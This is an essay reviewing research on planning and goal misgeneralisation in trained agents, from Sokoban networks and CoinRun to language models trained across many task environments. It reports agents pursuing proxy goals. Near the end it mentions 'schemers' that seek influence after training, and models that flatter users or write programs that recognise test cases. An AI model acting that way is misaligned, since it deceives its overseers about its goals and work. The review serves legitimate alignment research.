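A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's memory by adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates of these edits with those of random edits of similar strength, in percent.

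| Where the edit was made | Player's route: plan edit | Player's route: random edit | Box's route: plan edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second layer | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third layer | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

These levels were handmade and fairly easy. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on a standard set of hard levels. Their box probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When they edited the planned direction of a box, it moved accordingly 49% of the time on average. The rate rose to 82% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. Editing the player's planned steps worked only 7% of the time on average, far less often than on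 the handmade levels. On hard levels, the network's plan seems to consist mainly of where the boxes will go, with the player's steps following from that.

The edits tended to fail when they would have pushed a box into a dead end, and once the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one. This could mean that the network checks whether plans are feasible. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation, that at least some of the edits failed because they changed the memory of one square while its neighbours still held the old plan.

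### What extra thinking time buys

If the network builds its plan step by step, more time should improve the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues made the network wait for six steps at the start of each level, and it solved 4.7% more levels. The benefit was greater for levels with longer solutions. In the levels it could solve only with the extra time, the network without the wait pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Waiting seems to help by giving the network time to rule out a first push that makes immediate progress but would block a later one.

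The network also learned to take extra time to plan. Early in many levels, it walked in a small circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Its plan improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers made it wait six steps before moving, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more these networks stood still instead of circling, while the total time spent on both barely changed.

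I think this is the most persuasive result in either study. The score penalises delay, and a purely reactive policy would gain nothing from walking in a circle. Training preserved the circling because the computation it allowed raised the score more than the extra steps lowered it.

Bush and colleagues found that the two signs of planning develop together. They saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose memories contained clearer plans also gained more from extra time.

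### Whether the network compares alternatives

The two groups disagree about how the network plans. Bush and colleagues think the process closely resembles a search that runs forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets in parallel. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the usual sense of generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, and the network didn't need more time on levels where A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions. The network might instead start with one rough plan and keep repairing it.

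The network clearly predicts outcomes, and replacing blocked routes involves at least a simple comparison, so it plans in a minimal sense. If it only repairs a single plan, however, it falls short of Wentworth's search process, which accepts any of a broad range of goals. The network had only one kind of goal, and neither study tried to give it another. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) largely reverse-engineers how the network represents its future moves and constructs its plan.

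The planning carries over to unfamiliar levels. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage, which accepts only 10-by-10 boards, with probes that read the next move from the network's memory. Without retraining, the modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, some with three to four times the area and number of boxes it had trained on. It also solved simple zigzag corridors up to 15 squares wide but none of 16 or more, however long it waited. One would not expect a general search procedure to stop working at a particular size, so what the network learned is still limited by its training.

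Varied levels alone were not enough to produce these signs of planning, which appeared in some networks but not in others trained on the same levels. Guez and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same Sokoban levels. A simpler network with memory, but without DRC's board-shaped layout, solved only 74% of new levels, and they found no improvement when they gave a network of this type extra time. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network with no memory between moves, so DRC's design isn't strictly necessary. Short-sightedness is also unusually harmful in Sokoban because mistakes are permanent. Planning would help much less in a game that let the player undo a bad push, even with just as many levels.

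### Competence on unseen levels

Other research varies the number of training levels and measures only performance. Karl Cobbe and colleagues built the game CoinRun for this purpose in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can choose exactly how many levels to train on and test on others.

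Cobbe and colleagues extended the approach to a broader set of games, Procgen, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They trained each agent for 200 million steps on between 100 and 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels scored much higher on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took up to 10,000 levels. Beyond a certain point, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels, probably because easy levels prepared the agent for harder ones.

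The number of levels needed depends on how much they differ. According to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), about 1,000 levels are enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, while Procgen requires more than 10,000.

These results show that training moves agents from solutions specific to particular levels towards rules that work on all of them, but not that the rules involve planning. An agent could cross most CoinRun levels by running right and jumping when an obstacle is close, and this would work as well on new levels as on old ones. A small performance gap between old and new levels is therefore good evidence against memorisation but weak evidence of planning.

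More recent work has mostly asked the reverse question, whether planning helps with generalisation. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) built planning into agents and reports that focusing it on the relevant parts of a situation significantly improved performance outside the training tasks. Training for robustness could therefore favour planning where it arises. But because Zhao's agents had a planner by design, the result doesn't show whether training in varied environments would produce one.

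### The experiment that seems to be missing

The direct test would be to vary the diversity of the training environments and measure planning inside the resulting networks. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The closest is by Guez and colleagues, who trained DRC networks on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 Sokoban levels. They measured success on new levels but tested the effect of thinking time separately, and they didn't examine the networks' internals. Bush and colleagues did examine internals, but left the influence of the training conditions to future work.

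One result from Guez and colleagues is surprising if, as Ruthenis argues, agents generalise because they run out of room to memorise. They trained a larger and a smaller network on 10,000 levels. The larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower, so the network with more room to memorise relied on memorisation less. The larger network also did about three times as much computation per move, so it may have generalised better because it had more capacity to work out an answer.

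Researchers could combine the two kinds of study fairly simply by training the same DRC network on each of the three sets of levels, then fitting probes, editing the plans and measuring the benefit of waiting. The sizes of the sets are well suited to the memory argument. A typical solution in the largest set takes about 30 moves, or 60 bits at two bits per move. Solutions to 1,000 levels would take up 60,000 bits, which a network with 1.29 million parameters could store easily. Solutions to 900,000 levels would take up 54 million bits, more than the 41 million in the network's parameters at 32 bits each, although compression would reduce the space the solutions need.

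If networks learn to plan because they lack the memory to store solutions, the edits should have little effect in the network trained on 1,000 levels and a large effect in the one trained on 900,000. Under the compactness argument from Hubinger and colleagues, planning could appear even with few levels, because a program that solves puzzles can be shorter than a list of solutions. The comparison would have to account for overall competence, since Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. Varying the kind of diversity as well as the amount would also be useful, for instance by changing the rules for pushing boxes in some levels and only the wall colour in others.

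## Which goal an agent learns from varied training

The Sokoban networks had only one kind of goal, so the work on their plans doesn't show what goal a planner would learn from varied training. In the discussion under *In defense of wrapper minds*, Ruthenis argues that each added environment carries information about what R is and isn't, and that training builds this information into the agent. As the number of environments grows, fewer proxy goals agree with R in all of them, so the learned goal should get closer to R.

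A commenter replied that an agent can learn exactly what R is without adopting it as a goal. Ruthenis answered that an agent which works out R and decides to act on it is effectively an R-pursuer, because it would stop acting that way only in situations unlike its training, and more varied training leaves fewer of those. The commenter disagreed because such an agent still wants something else, and the range of situations outside training is practically unlimited. The commenter added that if Ruthenis were right, the problem of agents learning the wrong goal would gradually disappear as variety increased, and saw no strong reason to expect that.

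### Which goals survive

Suppose an agent plays a simple video game and earns its only reward by touching a round yellow coin. In every training level, the coin is at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The table lists some goals that would earn full reward in these levels and shows which still would after each of two changes. The first change moves the coin in some levels. The second also adds yellow gems that end the level without a reward.

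| Goal | Coin always at the end | Coin moves in some levels | Coin moves, and some levels have gems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run as far right as possible | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Reach the end wall | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Reach yellow objects | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Reach round objects | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Reach the coin | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Make the score go up | Survives | Survives | Survives |

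Moving the coin doesn't select against the goal of reaching yellow objects, because the coin is yellow in every position. The last two goals are harder to separate. If the score ever rose without a coin, training would reinforce whatever the agent had just done to raise it.

By a rough count, varying one feature of the rewarded object rules out only about half of the goals an agent could learn. Suppose the object has ten features that always occur together in training, such as its colour, shape and position. An agent could seek objects with any combination of these features, which gives 1,023 possible goals. If the object lacks one of the features in some levels, every combination that includes that feature fails there, and 511 remain. Varying the same feature in a thousand different ways still leaves 511. Varying five features leaves 31, and it takes nine to leave a single goal.

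Even this count may overstate how well variation rules out goals, because it assumes that training removes a goal as soon as it fails anywhere. A goal that fails in only a tiny share of episodes lowers average return so little that training may leave it in place.

### The first experiments

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in neural networks trained by reward. In this kind of failure, an agent stays capable in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal there. The researchers adapted games from Procgen and trained most agents on 100,000 levels, which differed so much in layout that memorised routes would not work. Later experiments still build on these designs.

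In the best-known experiment, an agent was trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. In test levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

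In a second game, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at random positions inside a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though heading for the corner no longer always led to the cheese. This is evidence against the simplest version of Ruthenis's argument, in which training removes a proxy as soon as it differs from R in some training environment.

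Another maze experiment put the target, a yellow diagonal line, in a random place each time, so the agent could not use position as a clue. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. In training, the target was always both yellow and a line, so the reward did not favour colour over shape or shape over colour. The agent's preference for colour came from the network's tendency to learn some features more easily than others.

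In the last game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because the agent came across them more often than it received reward. The result also resembles a problem Ngo and colleagues worry about, in which training reinforces gathering resources as a goal in itself.

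### Two proxies in one agent

Each agent in these experiments had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to adjust the actor, so one might expect both to learn the same proxy.

Langosco and colleagues found a mismatch between the agent's behavior in CoinRun and its critic's value estimates. In 950 images from the game, the estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and did not differ discernibly between images with and without the coin. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent kept running right and went through the wall in all 114 cases.

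The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but its critic assigned high value to being at the wall, and its actor moved right. This makes it doubtful that training on one reward must produce a single goal inside a network. It is limited evidence about the agent's behavior, though, because only the actor chooses moves after training, and the actor behaved consistently.

### When success changes the situation

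In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected examples in which a change other than moving the target revealed that an agent had learned the wrong goal. One was a grid world with apples, shields and monsters. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, and a shield destroyed the next monster to hit the agent. The best strategy was to collect shields while there were monsters and apples once there were none.

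Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields, so they ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix this. Even in the short episodes, agents earned points from apples and never from shields, so the reward did distinguish the two, but the agents had little reason to act on the difference.

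A second grid world rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first, the agent was so clumsy that every improvement in chopping earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less.

In both worlds, the agent's competence created a situation that earlier training had not covered. This counts against the idea that developers can collect enough environments beforehand, since a more capable agent will reach situations that weaker versions never reached. The tree-chopping agent eventually recovered, but only because it was still learning and the trees could grow back. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees permanently extinct.

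### A wrong goal in an adaptive agent

Researchers were looking for most of these failures, but Shah and colleagues also report one that nobody had designed. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, so no fixed order could work. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes led the way, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route after the partner left.

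Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed the partner closely, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far lower than it would have by moving at random. Its inputs included its recent rewards, so it had the information to notice the problem.

This agent was adaptive in the full sense, since it used its history to work out the order of the spheres, the only thing that varied in training. But because the partner's reliability never varied, the agent learned to rely on the partner. Its developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

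The language model Gopher did something similar on a much smaller scale. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression. The letters and numbers varied, but every expression had two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked the user a question first. For 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was.

Shah and colleagues also replicated the CoinRun experiment. Spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to collect it anywhere, which is encouraging because so little variation was needed. However, the maze agents needed a much wider spread, and in both games the researchers already knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues regard anticipating what to vary as a core difficulty. In their hypothetical example, an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to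 arrange someone's social life learns the goal of booking restaurants, and nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in its training.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

These experiments show that the wrong goal can emerge, but not which one to expect. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this. They trained agents to reach an object in small random mazes. The object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. They trained 108 agents on either one object or one followed by another. For 190 more agents, training also included mazes with a second object that earned no reward.

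After training, each agent faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. Some objects had colours or shapes the agent had never seen. The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, although training had not required this. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and those scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the clear-cut pairs they had held back.

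Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses of any colour to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, by contrast, colour had more influence than shape. The outcome therefore depends on the particular shapes, colours and network involved.

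Agents also kept parts of the goals they had learned earlier. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds. When the two objects shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the value of that feature and taught the agent much less about the second object's new feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the rewarded object's value only until the agent reaches it reliably. Most of the increase goes to the features the network learns fastest.

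For example, suppose every value starts at zero, training stops when the rewarded object's value reaches 3, and the network learns crosses twice as fast as diamonds or red. Training on a red cross alone adds 1 to red and 2 to crosses. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red is already worth 1.5, so the red cross needs only another 1.5 points. Red gets 0.5 of these and crosses get 1.

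| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The last two agents earned reward from the same two objects, but the first of them would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, and the second would choose the cross.

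The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It predicts which object an agent prefers based on the agent's training history, and is right in about 88% of clear-cut pairs. On a stricter measure that leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figure is 79%. A version that uses only the last stage of training does clearly worse. One that ignores the order of the stages does almost as well as the full model, so order seems to matter less overall than the table might suggest.

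### More aims, or fewer

If the model is right, different kinds of variety can have opposite effects on an agent's goals. Rewarding the agent for a new kind of object gives it something else to value, and nothing in that training removes the values it already has. Brown and Young found that agents whose training objects had a larger number of different features later pursued more kinds of object. Agents with two stages of training also trained for longer, which may explain part of this result.

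Putting a worthless object in the maze has the opposite effect. An agent that goes to it loses time and may miss its reward, so in the model, training tends to lower the value of the features that distinguish that object. The yellow gems in the coin example add this kind of variety.

In these experiments, agents trained with more kinds of reward learned more goals, which is closer to what shard theory predicts. A defender of Ruthenis's view could reply that all the rewarded objects are instances of one goal, reaching whatever earns reward, and that an agent trained on enough of them would learn that goal. The experiments cannot rule that out, because no agent trained on more than two objects, and the mazes gave no general sign of which objects would earn reward.

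The evidence is also limited because Brown and Young used one kind of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once. Their agents also encountered the different objects in separate stages, whereas domain randomisation mixes environments throughout training.

### Seeking out the levels that separate goals

The coin and cheese experiments suggest giving more training time to levels where the proxy fails, but developers often do not know which levels these are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using regret to find them, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret wherever that goal conflicts with the reward.

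Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and a mouse that always heads for the corner loses 0.8 whenever the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training levels, the mouse's average loss is only 0.008, which training may never correct. If the cheese is always elsewhere after training, the average loss rises to 0.8.

Minimax regret, which scores a policy by its largest regret in any level, does not allow this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can see which level it is in, so a perfect policy has no regret anywhere. A policy within 0.02 of that ideal has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level, and therefore an average regret of at most 0.02 on any mixture of those levels, including mixtures that never occurred in training. They also give a modified guarantee for agents that cannot see everything about the level.

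This theorem is perhaps the closest thing to a proof of what Ruthenis expects, but it covers only behaviour, and only in levels the training program can produce. If every piece of cheese in those levels is yellow, a mouse that seeks yellow objects has no regret. An agent with a different aim also has no regret if it acts on R in every available level. The theorem also assumes that the reward is right in the unusual levels, where developers are most likely to have specified it badly.

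### How well the remedy works

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in the top left corner of a maze in the first and on a dish in the second. The third had keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. They varied the share of training levels that separated the proxy from the true goal, from 10% down to one in 100,000.

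With plain domain randomisation, agents in the corner and chest worlds learned the proxy goal until about 10% of the levels separated it from the intended goal. About 1% was enough in the dish world, and 2% was enough in CoinRun. These results suggest that there is no general threshold a developer could rely on.

The regret-based methods keep a collection of levels where the agent's regret seems high and train it on those. One of them also makes small random changes to these levels to produce similar ones. In the corner world, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the levels separated the goals, while domain randomisation failed at that share. The method that changes levels worked in all three worlds at every share above zero when it was given the exact regret.

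Calculating the exact regret required a program that could solve each level, which developers won't usually have. Without one, the methods estimated regret by comparing the agent's latest results with its best return so far in that level. With the keys and chests, they underestimated regret in levels where chests were rare, because the agent hardly ever did well there by chance and so its best return was low. The training program then underused these levels, which would have corrected the goal, and the method that changed levels did worse than plain domain randomisation.

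When no training level distinguished between the goals, the regret-based methods could not find one that did, except for a version that could create such levels through random changes, such as moving the cheese out of the corner. Someone still had to design the changes to make this possible.

### Competence has to come first

An agent can pursue the wrong goal in a new environment only if its abilities still work there. Langosco and colleagues therefore list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralisation, because agents trained with too little variety tend to memorise sequences of moves that stop working elsewhere. Shah and colleagues also distinguish failures of ability from pursuit of the wrong goal. When they turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This was a failure of ability, so it gives no evidence about the agent's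 goal.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell these failures apart by comparing two explanations of a walker's path through a grid. The first is that the walker was heading for a particular square, and the second is that it was following a fixed rule about what to do when beside each kind of cell. The first explanation had a probability of 99.99% for paths that led directly to the wrong square, and 7% for paths that wandered at random unless they happened to cross a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths themselves, so they have yet to show that the test can sort the behaviour of trained networks.

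Neither group claims that its agents had agent structure, and an agent can run right and jump over obstacles without it. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what agents steer towards than about how they do it.

An agent's competence and its goal depend on different kinds of variation in training. New wall layouts teach a mouse to find its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it learns that the corner doesn't matter only if the cheese moves too. If the cheese stays in the corner, training on more mazes will mostly make the mouse better at reaching corners. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning by Ngo and colleagues that making abilities more robust without correcting the goal could lead to worse outcomes.

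## Language models trained across many task environments

The mazes and games in those experiments varied in a few ways that researchers chose. Developers now train language models on tens of thousands of tasks that differ in subject, tools, rules and criteria for success. This is the largest practical case of training on varied environments. It is also one of the hardest to interpret, because the model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing and receives each goal in words.

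### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict text, and then usually to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. In a typical coding episode, the model receives a description of a bug and access to the program that contains it. The model writes a command, the environment runs it and returns the output, and this continues until the model finishes or runs out of turns. A separate program then tests the repair and gives a reward if the repair works. The training program compares several attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the better ones more likely.

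The technical reports *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) give the number of tasks of each kind. They describe models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Xiaomi, respectively.

| Kind of task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing and writing software | 24,667 | 120,000 |
| Searching the web | 50,275 | 150,000 |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | not listed |
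| General tool use | 4,417 | 50,000 |

DeepSeek's general tasks come from 1,827 environments that another AI system built. That system fills a database, writes tools for querying it, sets an easy task, and writes a solution and a checker. It then gradually makes the task harder. In one example, the model must plan a three-day trip without repeating a hotel or restaurant, and the budget for meals depends on the price of the second night's hotel. A good plan is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

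Counts like these can overstate variety. DeepSeek also built tens of thousands of environments for repairing software, but a model can probably use the same few commands in most of them. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three practices that researchers call "environment scaling": collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building environments with new rules. Only the last requires a model to cope with unfamiliar actions, observations or consequences.

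### Adding more environments

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest experiment on the number of environments. Its 400 handwritten environments each generate unlimited problems, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or integrating a function. The problems in an environment get harder once the model solves 90% of those at its current level.

Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and trained four small language models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 others. Each collection contained all the smaller ones, and the training set-up was otherwise the same. Every model did better on the unseen environments when trained on a larger collection. The amount of data can't explain this, since even one environment can generate unlimited problems. Part of the improvement may be due to which environments were in the smaller collections, because the researchers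 drew only one sequence of collections.

In a second experiment, they took a model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six reasoning tests rose by 3.37 percentage points. More training on the original problems used over three times as much computation and raised the score by only 0.49 points. This is good evidence that new kinds of problem can help after old ones stop helping. But the model answered each problem in a single response, without tools, so the experiment shows that its reasoning improved but doesn't test whether it got better at acting over many steps.

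Two later studies used environments in which the model acts through tools. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on 10 synthetic environments made the model perform much worse on outside tests than it had with no further training, probably because it adapted too closely to them. Training on 100 environments produced substantial gains, and training on 526 produced larger ones.

*EnvFactory* (2026) trained models on 50, 75 and 85 environments and also found steady improvement. The gain from 75 to 85 was smaller than the gain from 50 to 75. The paper takes this as a sign that later environments overlapped with earlier ones, but one would expect a smaller gain from adding 10 environments than from adding 25, even without overlap.

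### When the kind of environment matters more

DeepSeek's engineers tested whether general tool-use tasks add anything to training on coding and search. They took a version of the model that had only imitated examples and trained it on the synthetic general tasks alone. It improved substantially on three tool-use tests, one of which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A version trained by reinforcement only on coding and search did not improve on these tests, although *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists many more coding and search tasks than general ones. The general tasks resemble the tests more closely than the coding and search tasks do, so the improvement may be due to that resemblance as much as to the variety of the tasks.

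Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes the opposite result for coding, where large-scale training on software tasks also improved the model's performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The two companies used different models and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that nobody can yet predict how far a given kind of training will transfer.

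*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 25,000 real programming problems with training on 20,000 synthetic ones from four environments. The model trained on synthetic problems did better on mathematics tests and solved more programming problems at least once in ten attempts. The two training sets differ in both the number of environments and the source of the problems, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

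### Large gains nearby, small gains elsewhere

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in one environment at a time and tested them in five. The five were WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, which requires answering questions with a search engine; TextCraft, which involves crafting items as in Minecraft; ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks; and BabyAI, a simple grid world. The table shows how many points the larger model gained or lost compared with its score before training.

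| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in other environments. Training transferred much better to harder tasks in the same environment. When the larger model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

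Some of the transfer between environments is easy to explain. Before training, the model tended to paste a shopper's entire request into WebShop's search bar. Training in SearchQA taught it to search for the key details, which also helps in WebShop.

Training in BabyAI had the worst result, cutting the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. If so, the model relied on something that never varied in training, as Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent did.

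Training in a second environment did not reliably fix such problems. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but its score fell to 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. Order also mattered, as training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than training in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues also trained a model on all five environments together. It did well in all of them, but there was no unseen environment left in which to measure transfer.

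Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. A larger model trained on thousands of environments may transfer its skills better. Higher scores on unseen tasks would be evidence of competence, but they would not show how strongly the model pursues a goal.

### Separating willingness from ability

A model can fail at a task because it lacks a skill or because it doesn't use a skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

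(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of capabilities − random score).

The score equals 1 for a model that does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 for one that does no better than chance. A model with poor abilities can therefore score 1 on a task it often fails.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm. Averaging four readings halves the error. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well the model measures by asking it only to estimate a block's height. They then simulated a builder who makes estimation errors as large as the model's and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

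Suppose the simulated builder's towers average 17 cm, the model's own towers average 16.5 cm, and towers of two random blocks average 15 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then 1.5/2, or 0.75.

Three other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height. In one, the model had to think of possible arrangements. In another, it also had to build the arrangement it chose despite random disturbances. The last combined everything, including the measuring. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025.

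Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when they also had to choose it, which suggests that the results did not just rank the models by ability.

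The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. They also ranked similarly, with some exceptions, on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

The method assumes that a model tries hard on the short tasks that measure its abilities. If it doesn't, the estimate of what it would score by fully using those abilities will be too low, and the model will look more goal-directed than it is. Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length, because these often made up the environment's responses. Developers have since replaced all eight models tested, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

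### Looking inside the model as well

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activity. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, had to reach a target square in small grid worlds that it could see in full as text. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no statistically significant difference. The model's choices therefore seem to have depended on the task rather than on a habit such as moving right.

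The model sometimes pursued a key it didn't need. When a key opened a door on the way to the target, the model collected it and succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short routes, one of which had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. This resembles the behaviour of the key-collecting agents in Langosco and colleagues' chest game, but reinforcement learning may not be the cause, because the instructions explained what keys and doors do, and keys often turn out to matter in human writing.

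The probes recovered plans for several moves and a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the target. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this information. After the model reasoned about its next move, information about the map became weaker and information about the immediate action became stronger. So the model had some parts of agent structure, though the probes can't show where its goal came from or whether it would keep the same goal elsewhere.

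### Three readings of a model that performs well everywhere

A language model that succeeds across thousands of environments might be following the goal in its instructions, in which case its aims would come from whoever writes them. It would then be a goal-conditioned policy, and if it succeeded at enough long goals, the theorem about such policies would imply that it has a world model.

It might instead seek whatever the checker rewards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* uses the term "fitness-seekers" for patterns of computation that aim at reward or at something closely tied to it, such as remaining influential after training. It contrasts these with "kludges", collections of aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering the user or writing a program that recognises the test cases. It also describes "schemers", which seek influence after training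 as a means to some other long-term goal.

A third possibility is that the model plays a role suited to its context. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that learning to predict text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The model might then work hard at a task because a helpful assistant would. This is similar to having context-dependent motives, but here the motives come largely from human writing.

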